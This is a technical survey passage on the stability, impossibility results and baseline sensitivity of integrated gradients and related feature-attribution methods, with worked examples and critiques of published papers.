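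Zero is the worst possible baseline for ReLU networks without bias terms. A bias term is a constant that the network adds to a weighted sum before applying ReLU. Without bias terms, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies every value inside the network by the same number, so it never switches a ReLU on or off. Every kink, where a ReLU switches, therefore consists of whole rays from the origin.

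With a zero baseline, the straight path lies on such a ray, so the slopes are constant along it. The average slope then equals the slope at the input, and integrated gradients reduces to multiplying each slope by the feature's value, the simple method it was meant to improve on. Wherever the slope for a feature jumps, its attribution jumps too, unless the feature's value is zero. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites theoretical and experimental work in which integrated gradients and similar methods behaved like this simple method on deep ReLU networks. Bias terms can make the slopes change along the path. The one-input network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the earlier example of why averaging helps, needs them to flatten out.

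### A limit for models with smooth gradients

Lundstrom and colleagues also proved that integrated gradients is Lipschitz continuous if the model's gradient is. Suppose that all inputs lie in a box with opposite corners a and b. Let M be the largest size of the slope for feature i, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, which limits how fast the slopes can change. The attribution of feature i then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

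M + |aᵢ − bᵢ| × L/2

To derive this, take two inputs x and y at a distance D, and write s(x) and s(y) for the average slope of feature i along their paths. The attributions are (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × s(x) and (yᵢ − x′ᵢ) × s(y), and their difference is

(xᵢ − yᵢ) × s(x) + (yᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (s(x) − s(y))

1. In the term with s(x) alone, the feature's values differ by at most D and the average slope is at most M in size, so the term is at most M × D.
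2. The two paths start together and separate steadily. After a fraction t they are t × D apart, so their slopes differ by at most L × t × D.
3. The average of t from 0 to 1 is 1/2, so the average slopes differ by at most L × D/2. The factor in front, yᵢ − x′ᵢ, is at most the width of the box, |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

Adding the two limits and dividing by D gives the bound.

For the product x₁·x₂ on the unit square, the slope for x₁ is x₂, which is at most 1, so M is 1. The gradient is (x₂, x₁), which changes exactly as fast as the input, so L is also 1. The bound is therefore 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. With baseline (0, 0), the attribution of x₁ is x₁·x₂/2, and its true Lipschitz constant is about 0.71. The bound has to hold for every baseline in the square, and a baseline of (0, 1) raises the true constant to about 1.12.

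A finite bound may still be too large to be useful. The function √((x₁ − x₂)² + 0.01²) rounds off the kink in the gap example and never differs from the original by more than 0.01. Its slopes still change from nearly −1 to nearly 1 within a few hundredths of a unit, so L is 200. On the unit square, the bound for x₁ is about 101, and with baseline (0, 0) the true constant is about 71. Rounding the kink, much like moving the baseline, replaces the jump in the attribution with a very steep slope.

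Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, note that modern architectures normally use smooth components, which curve where a ReLU has a corner. The favourable result therefore applies to most recent models. But Myana et al. also point out that the relevant constants generally cannot be computed for deep networks, so a user does not know how large the bound is.

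They extend the analysis of their own variant of integrated gradients to ReLU networks by using a smoothed copy of the network, which averages the network's output over random noise of width σ added to the input. A smaller σ brings the copy as close to the original as we like, but the bound on how fast the copy's gradient changes grows in proportion to 1/σ, so the guarantee disappears as the copy approaches the original. Kinks take up no volume in the input space, but the gap example shows that they can still do harm, because a path can lie entirely on one side of a kink.

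### Averaging over noise and removing features

SmoothGrad, another gradient method, averages the gradients at many copies of the input, each with random noise added, instead of averaging along a path. Near a kink, some copies fall on each side, and a small move of the input changes the proportions only slightly.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad is Lipschitz continuous even for models with kinks. If the gradient's length never exceeds G and the noise has standard deviation σ, they give the constant as G/(2σ). It should be G/σ, because their proof mixes two definitions of the distance between probability distributions. For example, the function |x| has G = 1, so the printed limit is 0.5/σ, but its SmoothGrad value rises at a rate of about 0.8/σ at zero. Wang and colleagues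 prove a different bound, 2B/σ², for models whose output never exceeds B in absolute value. This bound requires no limit on the slopes, so it suits classifiers that output probabilities.

In the gap example with σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad gives about (−0.03, 0.03) at (1, 1.005) and (0.03, −0.03) at (1, 0.995), whereas integrated gradients gives values close to 1 and −1. The SmoothGrad figures are exact averages, and using a finite number of noisy copies adds some random variation.

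SmoothGrad loses completeness because it returns average slopes rather than shares of the output. Some users instead average the integrated gradients over noisy copies of the input. These attributions add up to the change in the average output over the copies, which can differ from the change at the input itself. At (1, 1) with σ = 0.1, they sum to about 0.11, although the model's output there is 0.

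Some attribution methods remove features by replacing them with baseline values, or with values from the data, and record how the output changes. The Shapley–Shubik rule works this way. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proved that robustness guarantees for a large family of such methods need only a Lipschitz continuous model, whereas those for gradient methods need a Lipschitz continuous gradient. Most deep networks, including those with ReLU components, meet the weaker condition.

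The proof works because these methods combine the model's outputs and never use its slopes. If two inputs are a distance D apart, they are still at most D apart after we reset the same features to the baseline in both. If the model has Lipschitz constant K, its outputs for the two reset inputs therefore differ by at most K × D. For the Shapley–Shubik rule with d features, the whole list of attributions then differs by at most 2√d × K × D.

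For the gap example, d is 2 and K is √2, so the limit is 4 per unit of distance. At (1, 1 + ε/2), switching x₁ to its input value first raises the output by 1, and switching it second lowers the output by 1. These average to 0, so x₂ gets the whole ε/2. At (1, 1 − ε/2), the same calculation gives ε/2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The Shapley–Shubik attributions therefore change by about 0.71 per unit of distance, well below the limit. Integrated gradients satisfies the same 2017 axioms, but its attributions jump between these two inputs.

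The guarantee weakens as the number of features grows. For an image with 10,000 pixels, the factor 2√d is 200, though Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as often too conservative. The guarantee also weakens for methods that replace removed features with values that are typical given the remaining ones. If one feature is nearly a combination of the others, a small change in those others can shift the filled-in values a lot.

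### Whether attributions should be continuous

Stability alone is easy to achieve. Dividing the change in output equally among all features satisfies completeness, and the resulting attributions are Lipschitz continuous whenever the model is, but they give no information about individual features.

Myana and colleagues also measured large changes in integrated gradients on trained image networks. They propose a method that divides each small change in output along the path among the features, with weights that depend on the squared slopes. A setting called the temperature controls how unequal the weights are. Raising it lowers part of their bound on instability, but at high temperatures the weights become nearly equal and the attributions no longer distinguish between features.

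The weights are also never zero, which breaks the dummy axiom. For example, with the model F(x₁, x₂) = x₁, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), x₂ receives about 0.42 of the output of 1 at a temperature of 3, although F does not depend on x₂. Myana and colleagues found this temperature effective for image networks, but they caution that a more stable explanation is not necessarily faithful to the model.

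Sometimes an attribution ought to change quickly. Lundstrom and colleagues argue that integrated gradients should be more sensitive for more sensitive models. In the gap example, raising x₁ narrows the gap when x₁ is the smaller feature and widens it when x₁ is the larger. The attribution of x₁ changes sign exactly where this effect does, so it correctly indicates which way to move x₁ on both sides of the kink. The attributions are much less helpful for explaining an output of 0.005, because the two features' contributions are each about 1 in size, have opposite signs and nearly cancel.

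Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that continuity can conflict with correct advice about how to change a model's decision. They consider people, such as rejected loan applicants, who can alter their features only by a limited distance. An attribution provides recourse if, whenever a good enough result is within reach, the person can get one by moving in the attribution's direction. The attribution's scale does not matter. Under mild conditions, for every goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both provide recourse and be continuous. The theorem also rules out Lipschitz continuity, since every Lipschitz continuous method is continuous.

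The function x² shows why. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can move x by at most 1.

1. Moving right by 1 adds 2x + 1 to the output, which is enough if x is at least −0.25.
2. Moving left by 1 adds 1 − 2x, which is enough if x is at most 0.25.
3. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.25, where only a move to the left works, and positive above 0.25, where only a move to the right works.
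4. A continuous attribution has to pass through zero somewhere between these values. A zero gives no direction, although both directions would work there.

The Shapley–Shubik rule has this problem in the gap example. Its attributions change gradually, but at (1, 1) they are (0, 0), even though moving either feature would widen the gap.

Integrated gradients can also give wrong advice where it is continuous. Fokkema and colleagues use the bell-shaped function e^(−x²) with baseline 0 and a person who wants to lower the output. With a single feature, the attribution is the whole change in output, e^(−x²) − 1, which is negative for every x except 0. At x = 2 the attribution is about −0.98, which points to the left. But moving left to 1 raises the output from 0.02 to 0.37, while moving right lowers it. The attribution is negative because the output is below its baseline value, and this does not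 show which direction would lower it further. Integrated gradients is continuous for continuous models with one feature, but the gap example shows that it is not continuous in general, so the paper is wrong to describe it as always continuous.

Counterfactual explanations, which are designed to give advice, have the opposite weakness. They give the nearest input that would lead to the desired decision, so they always provide recourse if any is available, but they can change abruptly when the input barely moves. Suppose a model rejects every point inside a circle. The shortest way out leads directly away from the centre, so two people just to the left and right of the centre receive opposite advice. Both receive correct advice, and no choice of direction at the centre can make the explanation continuous.

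Some models avoid the conflict. If the acceptable inputs form a convex region, so that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it, each person has a single nearest acceptable point, which moves continuously with the person's features. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but adding one squared feature can make the region non-convex, and Fokkema and colleagues expect problems with most non-trivial models. When the purpose is advice, they would put recourse ahead of continuity. They also suggest reporting the whole set of helpful directions instead of a single one, because a set that contains both left and right can change gradually where a single direction would have to switch abruptly.

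## Proofs about what complete and linear attributions can reveal

When a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines that feature's attribution, which is the whole change in output, f(x) − f(x′). Integrated gradients, the Shapley–Shubik rule and every other complete method therefore give the same attribution. It depends only on the model's outputs at the input x and the baseline x′, regardless of how the model behaves near x.

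Two small functions show the consequences, with baseline 0 and input 2:

- 3x − x² rises from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input, so the attribution is 2. But the slope at the input is −1, and raising x to 3 lowers the output to 0.
- x² − 2x equals 0 at both the baseline and the input, so the attribution is 0. But the slope at the input is 2, and raising x to 3 raises the output to 3.

A positive attribution therefore does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero does not imply that the model is insensitive to the feature. Published work can suggest otherwise. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which uses Shapley values to explain predicted risks, states that a positive attribution means the feature "generally increases the output". This is reasonable as a comparison of the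 patient's value with baseline values, but it does not imply that a higher value would increase the risk further.

The problem remains with more features. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that if a model uses only one of its features, completeness and dummy require that feature to receive the whole change in output and the others to receive zero. Linearity extends this to sums of one-feature functions. For f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), each feature gets the change in its own term, whichever path a method follows. Every method that satisfies these three axioms gives the same attributions for such additive models, so choosing a different one does not help.

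### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024. They treat using an attribution as a hypothesis test, in which a user answers a yes-or-no question about the model by looking at the attribution. For example, if a model uses drug dose and other measurements to predict a patient's recovery, a doctor might ask whether a slightly higher dose would raise the prediction.

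The sensitivity of a rule for answering is its lowest probability of answering yes across the models where yes is correct. Its specificity is its lowest probability of answering no across the models where no is correct. A rule that ignores the attribution and answers yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. These add up to 1, so a useful rule needs a sum greater than 1.

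The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The question concerns only the model's behaviour within a fixed distance of the input, and the baseline, or at least some of the baselines if there are several, lies further away.
- The class of possible models is rich enough that behaviour near the input does not restrict behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, since they can continue any local shape with pieces of any steepness.

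Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can have a specificity above 1 − sensitivity, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than random guessing.

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attributions. We can add to any model a function of feature j alone that is zero near the input and equals c at the baseline. This leaves the model unchanged near the input. By linearity, the new attributions are the old ones plus those of the added function. By completeness and dummy, the added function gives feature j an attribution of 0 − c and the other features nothing. Since c can be any number, we can repeat this for each feature to give the model any attributions we choose, including those of a model that behaves differently near the input.

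Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 2, and we want to know whether a model increases or decreases between 1.5 and 2.5. The model x increases there and has an attribution of 2. The model −x decreases there and has an attribution of −2. Now add to −x a function that climbs from −4 at the baseline to 0 at 1.5 and stays at 0. The sum still decreases between 1.5 and 2.5, but it is −4 at the baseline and −2 at the input, so its attribution is 2, the same as that of x.

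If a rule outputs "rising" with probability p given this attribution, it is correct for the first model with probability p and for the second with probability 1 − p, so its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. Giving the rule the prediction as well would not help, because adding 4 to the second model makes both models output 2 at the input and leaves the attribution unchanged.

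Dummy is essential when there are several features. Without it, a method could set the attribution of x₁ to the slope for x₁ at the input and assign the rest of the change in output to x₂. This method would be complete and linear, and it would reveal how the model responds to x₁. Integrated gradients satisfies dummy, so it cannot assign attributions this way.

The same construction applies to other questions about local behaviour. An auditor looking for spurious features may ask whether the model ignores a feature near the input, and a rejected loan applicant may ask which change would help. Fokkema and colleagues found that advising the applicant on what to change conflicts with continuity, but the impossibility theorem applies whether or not the attributions are continuous.

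The theorem rules out a guarantee that complete and linear attributions reveal local behaviour. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) misreport it as showing that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", but integrated gradients satisfies both. In their own theorem, they use "complete" in a different sense, to describe a ranking that puts every feature in order.

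### Why the plain gradient can succeed

The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can be used to tell the direction of a feature's effect correctly in a small enough neighbourhood. If the slope at the input is positive, raising the feature by a small enough amount raises the output.

That distance depends on the model. At x = 0, the function x − 10x² has a slope of 1, but moving to 0.2 lowers the output from 0 to −0.2. Whatever distance the user fixes in advance, a rich class contains models whose output reverses direction within it. For those models the gradient gives the wrong answer too, so its advantage is limited to very small changes.

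The slopes near the input are only part of the average that integrated gradients takes, and slopes elsewhere can outweigh them. A limit on the slopes reduces the ambiguity. Suppose that the slope of a one-feature model always lies between −1 and 1, the baseline is 2 units below the input, and the neighbourhood extends 0.5 units to either side of the input. If the model falls at the full rate throughout the neighbourhood, its output drops by 0.5 there before reaching the input and can rise by at most 1.5 between the baseline and the neighbourhood. Its attribution is therefore at most 1, so an attribution of 1.5 would rule this model out. Any attribution between −1 and 1 fits both a model that falls at the full rate near the input and one that rises at the full rate there.

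The possible error is even smaller for models that are nearly linear. Let L again be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, and D the distance from baseline to input. By the same averaging as in the bound for smooth models, the average slope along the path differs from the slope at the input by at most L × D/2. If the slope at the input is larger than this in absolute value, the average slope has the same sign. For 3x + 0.1x², with baseline 0 and input 1, L is 0.2. The attribution is 3.1, and the slope at the input multiplied by the distance is 3.2, so the difference equals the bound of 0.1.

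Even then, a user has to consider whether the baseline is above or below the input. For the linear model −2x with baseline 3 and input 1, the attribution is 4, although raising x lowers the output. Dividing the attribution by the input minus the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ = −2, recovers the slope of −2.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves a more general version of the result for nearly linear models. It covers all methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy, provided that a small change in the model's outputs causes only a proportionally small change in the attributions. Integrated gradients does not meet this condition. Adding 0.001·sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) to a model changes no output by more than 0.001. But with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), it changes the attributions by 1 and −1, because the path runs along the line where the added term is steepest. The direct bound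 still holds, but L is so large here that the bound is useless. For ReLU networks, no such L exists because their slopes jump.

### How often the sign is wrong

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the attribution would mislead someone in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for functions of the form axⁿ − x, where the sign of the attribution is wrong about local behaviour between 25% and 50% of the time. Their proof assumes the baseline distribution has mean zero, but they do not list this assumption.

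The rate depends heavily on the set-up, as a version with a single baseline of 0 and an input of 1 shows. The attribution is then a − 1, and the slope at the input is na − 1. Their signs differ exactly when a lies between 1/n and 1. How often this happens depends on how we draw a:

| Exponent n | a from a standard normal distribution | a spread evenly between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 50% |
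| 10 | 30% | 90% |
| Limit for large n | 34% | 100% |

With the normal distribution, the attribution's sign matches the slope's more often than not, so it carries some information. When a is between 0 and 1, the attribution is always negative while the slope is usually positive for large n, so the sign is wrong more than half the time. Neither distribution describes trained networks, so how often attributions mislead about those is an empirical question, which Bilodeau and colleagues also studied in experiments.

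### Attributions that depend only on the local linear function

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found a related conflict. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within each region its output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Weak dependence requires the attribution to depend on the input only through its region's weights and constant, so all inputs in a region must get the same attribution. The plain gradient satisfies this because it returns the weights.

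The usual definition of completeness leads directly to a conflict, because the output generally changes as the input moves within a region, so the sum of the attributions has to change too. Even the linear model 3x fails, since its attribution with baseline 0 is 3x, which changes with x. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore use a broader definition, under which an attribution is complete if some formula can recover the output, or its difference from the output at the baseline, from the attributions and the inputs. For 3x, the weight 3 is enough as the attribution, because the formula can multiply it by x.

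They prove that the two properties still conflict in general. A linear function of D features has D weights and a constant, or D + 1 numbers, but its attribution has only D. Some different functions must therefore share an attribution, so no formula can recover the outputs of both from it. This step requires attributions to vary continuously with the weights and the constant, because a discontinuous code could pack D + 1 numbers into D. The conflict has exceptions, such as networks without bias terms, or an input and baseline in the same region, where the constants cancel.

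Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that jumps, which a ReLU network cannot do. The following network gives the same attributions in their example:

x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1)

Its weights are (1, 3) where both features are below 1, and (3, 1) where both are above 1. With baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives

| Input | Weights at the input | Attributions |
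|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) |

At all three inputs, the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but the attributions rank x₂ higher at the first input, both features equally at the second, and x₁ higher at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. Changing the path would not change the attributions, because the network is additive and every method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy gives the same ones. The attributions do correctly measure how much the output falls when one feature is reset to 0. At (1.5, 1.5), it falls by 3.5 when x₂ is reset and by 2.5 when x₁ is reset.

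The solution Srinivas and Fleuret propose is to attribute part of the output to the network's bias terms. For a ReLU network with biases bₖ, they prove that

F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ × ∂F/∂bₖ

In the example, each ReLU contains a bias of −1. Where both features are above 1, these biases contribute −2 and 2. At (4, 4) the total is 12 + 4 − 2 + 2 = 16, and at (1.5, 1.5) it is 4.5 + 1.5 − 2 + 2 = 6. Both totals equal the output. The slopes and the bias contributions are the same throughout the region, so this longer list satisfies both weak dependence and the broad form of completeness, and it needs no baseline.

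But the method answers less of the original question. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it credits the whole output to the constant 1 outside the ReLU and nothing to x. The split among biases also depends on how the network is written. The function x − ReLU(x − 1) is identical, but the method credits its output to the bias inside the ReLU, which breaks implementation invariance. For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the contributions of inputs and biases into a single FullGrad map. They acknowledge that this map, like any other with one number per pixel, cannot have both properties.

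In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues try to recover weak dependence by choosing baselines in the same region as the input. The slopes are then constant along the path, so the attribution of feature i is its slope multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Their proof drops the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ on the grounds that both points lie in the same region, but this factor still varies within the region. In the network above, the baseline (1.4, 1.1) lies in the same region as the input (1.5, 1.5). The attributions are 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for x₁ and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for x₂, so x₂ still ranks above x₁.

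Dividing by the factor would restore weak dependence, but the result would be the plain gradient, with its original weakness. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), an input of 2 and a local baseline of 1.5 lie on the same flat stretch, so x gets zero attribution. Yang and colleagues cannot identify a deep network's regions directly, so they group training images by the network's output scores and draw baselines from the input's group. But images with similar scores need not lie in the same region. The method outperformed other path methods in their ImageNet tests, but those results do not show that it satisfies weak dependence.

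### Local questions and questions about the baseline

Both impossibility results concern the model's behaviour near the input, whereas integrated gradients explains the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. A defender of the method can fairly say that it should not be judged on a question it does not address. In a one-feature model, resetting the feature to its baseline value changes the output by f(x′) − f(x), which is exactly the negative of the feature's attribution. The same is true of each feature in an additive model.

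When features interact, even this reading fails. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), x₂ gets no attribution, although resetting it alone would remove the entire output. Completeness guarantees that the total is right, but an individual attribution need not equal the effect of any particular change. The defence also requires a baseline that gives a comparison the user cares about. For example, a doctor considering a slightly higher dose does not want to know how the current dose compares with zero.

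For local questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model directly on the relevant inputs. The doctor could enter the higher dose and look at the new prediction.

### Whether completeness is worth requiring

The theorem also raises the question of whether users should want completeness at all. The main argument for it is that it gives attributions a unit. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* defends completeness because it keeps attributions on roughly the same scale as the model's output, such as a probability. The paper's model uses several features from each physiological signal, and adding their attributions gives the signal's share of the prediction. Averaging them would put the result on a different scale.

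*Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) presents a method that summarises attributions over a whole dataset. The method relies on completeness, which makes each example's attributions reflect the sign and size of its prediction relative to the baseline. Without completeness or another rule that fixes the scale, doubling every attribution would be equally acceptable, and a user could not tell whether 0.3 was a large share or a small one.

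The argument against completeness is that it makes the attribution account for the model's behavior all the way from the baseline to the input, including its slopes at inputs near the baseline, which may be unlike anything the model will ever process. Someone who wants to know what matters in a particular photograph has little reason to care how the network responds to a nearly black one.

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, also object to requiring completeness, and point out that some power indices in game theory lack it. One is the Banzhaf index, which is the average change in the output when a feature switches on, taken over all combinations of the other features. For x₁·x₂·x₃ with every feature going from 0 to 1, switching a feature on changes the output only if the other two are already on, which is one combination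 in four. Each feature therefore gets 1/4, and the total is 3/4, although the output rises by 1. The Shapley–Shubik index gives each feature 1/3. Both indices rank the features equally here and differ only in scale.

Leino and colleagues instead average the slope over a set of inputs that the user chooses to match the question. A single input gives the plain gradient, and the line from a baseline to x gives a measure similar to integrated gradients. A user with a local question can choose inputs near x. For 3x − x² at x = 2, averaging the slope between 1.5 and 2.5 gives −1, which has the correct sign because the output is falling there. Integrated gradients with baseline 0 gives 2.

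A method that gives up completeness can still fail to show whether the output is rising or falling near the input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* calls completeness and dummy overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. One method in its framework fixes a feature at its value and averages the model's output over the possible values of the others. With a single feature, there is nothing to average over, so the attribution is f(x). For 3x − x² at x = 2, this is again 2, which does not show that the output is falling. To reveal the direction, a method has to compare outputs or slopes near the input.

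Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements in the field to incompatible sets of axioms rather than faulty implementations, and the dispute over completeness fits that description. A customer who asks which features account for a premium €200 above the standard rate needs attributions that add up to €200. Completeness does not help if the customer asks whether driving less would lower the premium, because the insurer then has to check what the model predicts for a lower mileage.

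## Experiments that shift the input and leave predictions unchanged

An insurer who wants to explain why a premium is above the standard rate has to use a standard customer as the baseline. Many users leave the baseline at zero instead, and what zero represents depends on the data's encoding. For example, an image of zeros is black if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and white if they run from −1 to 0.

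Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested whether shifting the input encoding changes the explanation of a prediction when the prediction itself stays the same. They proposed a further axiom, input-shift invariance (which they called "input invariance"), that requires the explanation to stay the same too.

### How the shifted network works

Write w for the weights of a neuron in the first layer and b for its bias. Kindermans and colleagues add a fixed vector m to every input and change each first-layer bias to b − w·m. Before the ReLU, the neuron's value is then

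w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

which is what the original network computes from the original input. The later layers therefore receive the same numbers and produce the same prediction. The slopes also stay the same, because none of the weights has changed.

The original network classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons each and reached 98.3% accuracy after ten passes through the training images. Subtracting 1 from every pixel moved the values from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. With the new biases, the second network had the same accuracy without further training.

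The researchers then compared the two networks' heatmaps, which show each pixel's score as a colour.

| Method | Heatmaps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Identical | The slopes do not change |
| Guided Backprop, PatternNet | Identical | The weights do not change |
| Gradient multiplied by input | Different | The pixel values change |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Different | The baseline stays at 0 while the data move |
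| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Identical | The baseline moves from 0 to −1 with the data |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Different | The method implicitly uses a reference point of zero |
| PatternAttribution | Identical | The reference point comes from the data's covariance, which added constants do not affect |

Guided Backprop and PatternNet are meant to find the input patterns that activate a network's neurons. PatternAttribution, a related method, divides the prediction among the pixels. Averaging over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, changed none of these outcomes.

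"Black" here means the smallest pixel value in the dataset, measured after the shift. For the original network, the black and zero baselines are the same image. For the shifted network, the zero baseline is white, so the experiment in effect compares a black baseline with a white one. MNIST digits are white on black. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so a black baseline gives zero attribution to pure black background pixels, and a white baseline gives zero attribution to the pure white parts of the digit.

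The plain gradient depends only on the function a network computes, so Kindermans and colleagues are mistaken when they add that it would fail the test if the two networks had different weights but identical outputs. Their warning is correct for methods such as Guided Backprop, whose results depend on how the network computes the function.

### The checkerboard and the cat

A black baseline passes the first test only because that test shifted every pixel by the same amount. Kindermans and colleagues next added a checkerboard pattern to all the images and adjusted the biases to match. The checkerboard then appeared in the integrated gradients heatmaps with either baseline, but not in the PatternAttribution heatmaps.

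Suppose the pattern adds 0.5 to every other square and nothing to the rest. The smallest pixel value in the dataset is still 0, so the black baseline remains a uniform image of zeros. A background pixel in a raised square now differs from the baseline by 0.5, so it receives an attribution wherever the average slope is not zero. Background pixels in the other squares equal the baseline, so their attribution is zero.

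A shift can also make the heatmap show a chosen picture. When a method multiplies each slope gᵢ by the pixel's value, pixel i of the shifted image gets a score of gᵢ × (xᵢ + mᵢ). Setting mᵢ = sᵢ/gᵢ − xᵢ makes this score equal any desired number sᵢ, provided the slope is not zero. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the desired heatmap for an image of a digit, and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in this method's heatmap and in those of layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a zero or a black baseline, although the formula was not designed for those other methods.

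The researchers point out that anyone looking at the heatmap would notice a cat, but that a similar manipulation of an audio or language model could go undetected. The manipulator would still have to control both the data preparation and the network's biases, and the user would have to keep the old baseline. The formula also uses the slopes for one image, so the same shift might not produce a cat in the heatmaps of other images.

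Whether a network's biases can cancel the input shift also depends on its architecture. Kindermans and colleagues call their network convolutional in one place, but they describe a fully connected one, in which each neuron has its own weights for the whole image. In a convolutional network, the same bias applies at every position, so it cannot cancel a pattern that varies across the image. A manipulator would have to add a step that subtracts the pattern first.

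### Why shifting the data amounts to moving the baseline

The paper does not spell out that all its results for integrated gradients follow from a simple identity. Write F₁ for the original network and F₂ for the shifted one, so that F₂(z) = F₁(z − m). With a baseline of zero, the shifted network gives feature i the attribution

IGᵢ(x + m, 0, F₂) = (xᵢ + mᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F₁/∂xᵢ (α(x + m) − m) dα

The point α(x + m) − m equals −m + α(x − (−m)), which lies on the straight line from −m to x. The factor xᵢ + mᵢ is the distance xᵢ − (−mᵢ). The right-hand side is therefore the attribution for the original network with baseline −m:

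IG(x + m, 0, F₂) = IG(x, −m, F₁)

For the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the attributions are (1/2, 1/2). If we add m = (1, 0) to the data, the input becomes (2, 1) and the model becomes (z₁ − 1)·z₂. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), z₁ equals 2α and z₂ equals α.

- The slope for z₁ is z₂, which averages 1/2. Multiplied by the distance of 2, this gives 1.
- The slope for z₂ is z₁ − 1 = 2α − 1, which averages 0, so z₂ gets 0.

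The attributions change from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0), although every prediction stays the same. The original model also gives (1, 0) with a baseline of (−1, 0). A shift of (k, 0) gives ((1 + k)/2, (1 − k)/2), so k = 3 produces (2, −1), and larger shifts produce more extreme values. Each pair sums to 1, as completeness requires.

The identity also shows how unrealistic an accidental baseline can be. Adding 1 to every MNIST pixel shifts the data to the range 1 to 2. A zero baseline then corresponds to −1 in the original encoding, which is darker than black, so at least the first half of the path consists of inputs that no photograph could produce.

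Implementation invariance does not prevent this. It applies to two models that give the same output for the same input, whereas F₁ and F₂ agree only when their inputs differ by m.

### The reply from affine scale invariance

A defender of integrated gradients can answer that the method satisfies affine scale invariance. Applying that axiom to each feature in turn gives

IG(x + m, x′ + m, F₂) = IG(x, x′, F₁)

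If the baseline shifts with the data, adding any constant to the input, including the checkerboard or the cat, leaves the attributions from integrated gradients unchanged. The failure therefore comes from always using zero as the baseline. Multiplying the gradient by the input can't be fixed this way because it has no baseline to shift.

Completeness strengthens this reply. If an attribution method is complete and the user keeps the same baseline x′ for both networks, the attributions must sum to F₁(x) − F₁(x′) for the original network and to F₁(x) − F₁(x′ − m) for the shifted one. The attributions can agree for every m only if F₁ is constant. Every complete method with a fixed baseline therefore fails the test, including the Shapley–Shubik rule, so failing it is no reason to prefer another complete method to integrated gradients. The test can still compare rules for choosing the baseline.

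| Baseline | Same constant added to every feature | A different constant for each feature |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Attributions can change | Attributions can change |
| Smallest value in the whole dataset | No change | Attributions can change |
| Smallest or mean value of each feature | No change | No change |
| A particular example from the data | No change | No change |

Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data as a partial remedy. Subtracting each feature's mean removes any added constant. This works by replacing the original zero baseline with the mean of the data, although the user may not notice the change.

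Tan (2022) repeated the experiment on MNIST in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*. Adding 0.5 to both every pixel and the zero baseline recovered the original heatmap, as the identity implies. Tan reports that adding a cross-shaped pattern to both the input and the baseline did not restore the heatmap, and concludes that all baselines fail under uneven shifts.

That conclusion is wrong because the identity holds for every vector m. Tan supports the conclusion by measuring how uncertain the network is about images whose pixels all have the same value. But a baseline with a cross added to it does not have uniform pixels, so these measurements do not describe the path integrated gradients would follow. The mismatch must come from the implementation, for example from a bias or baseline that did not shift by exactly the same pattern.

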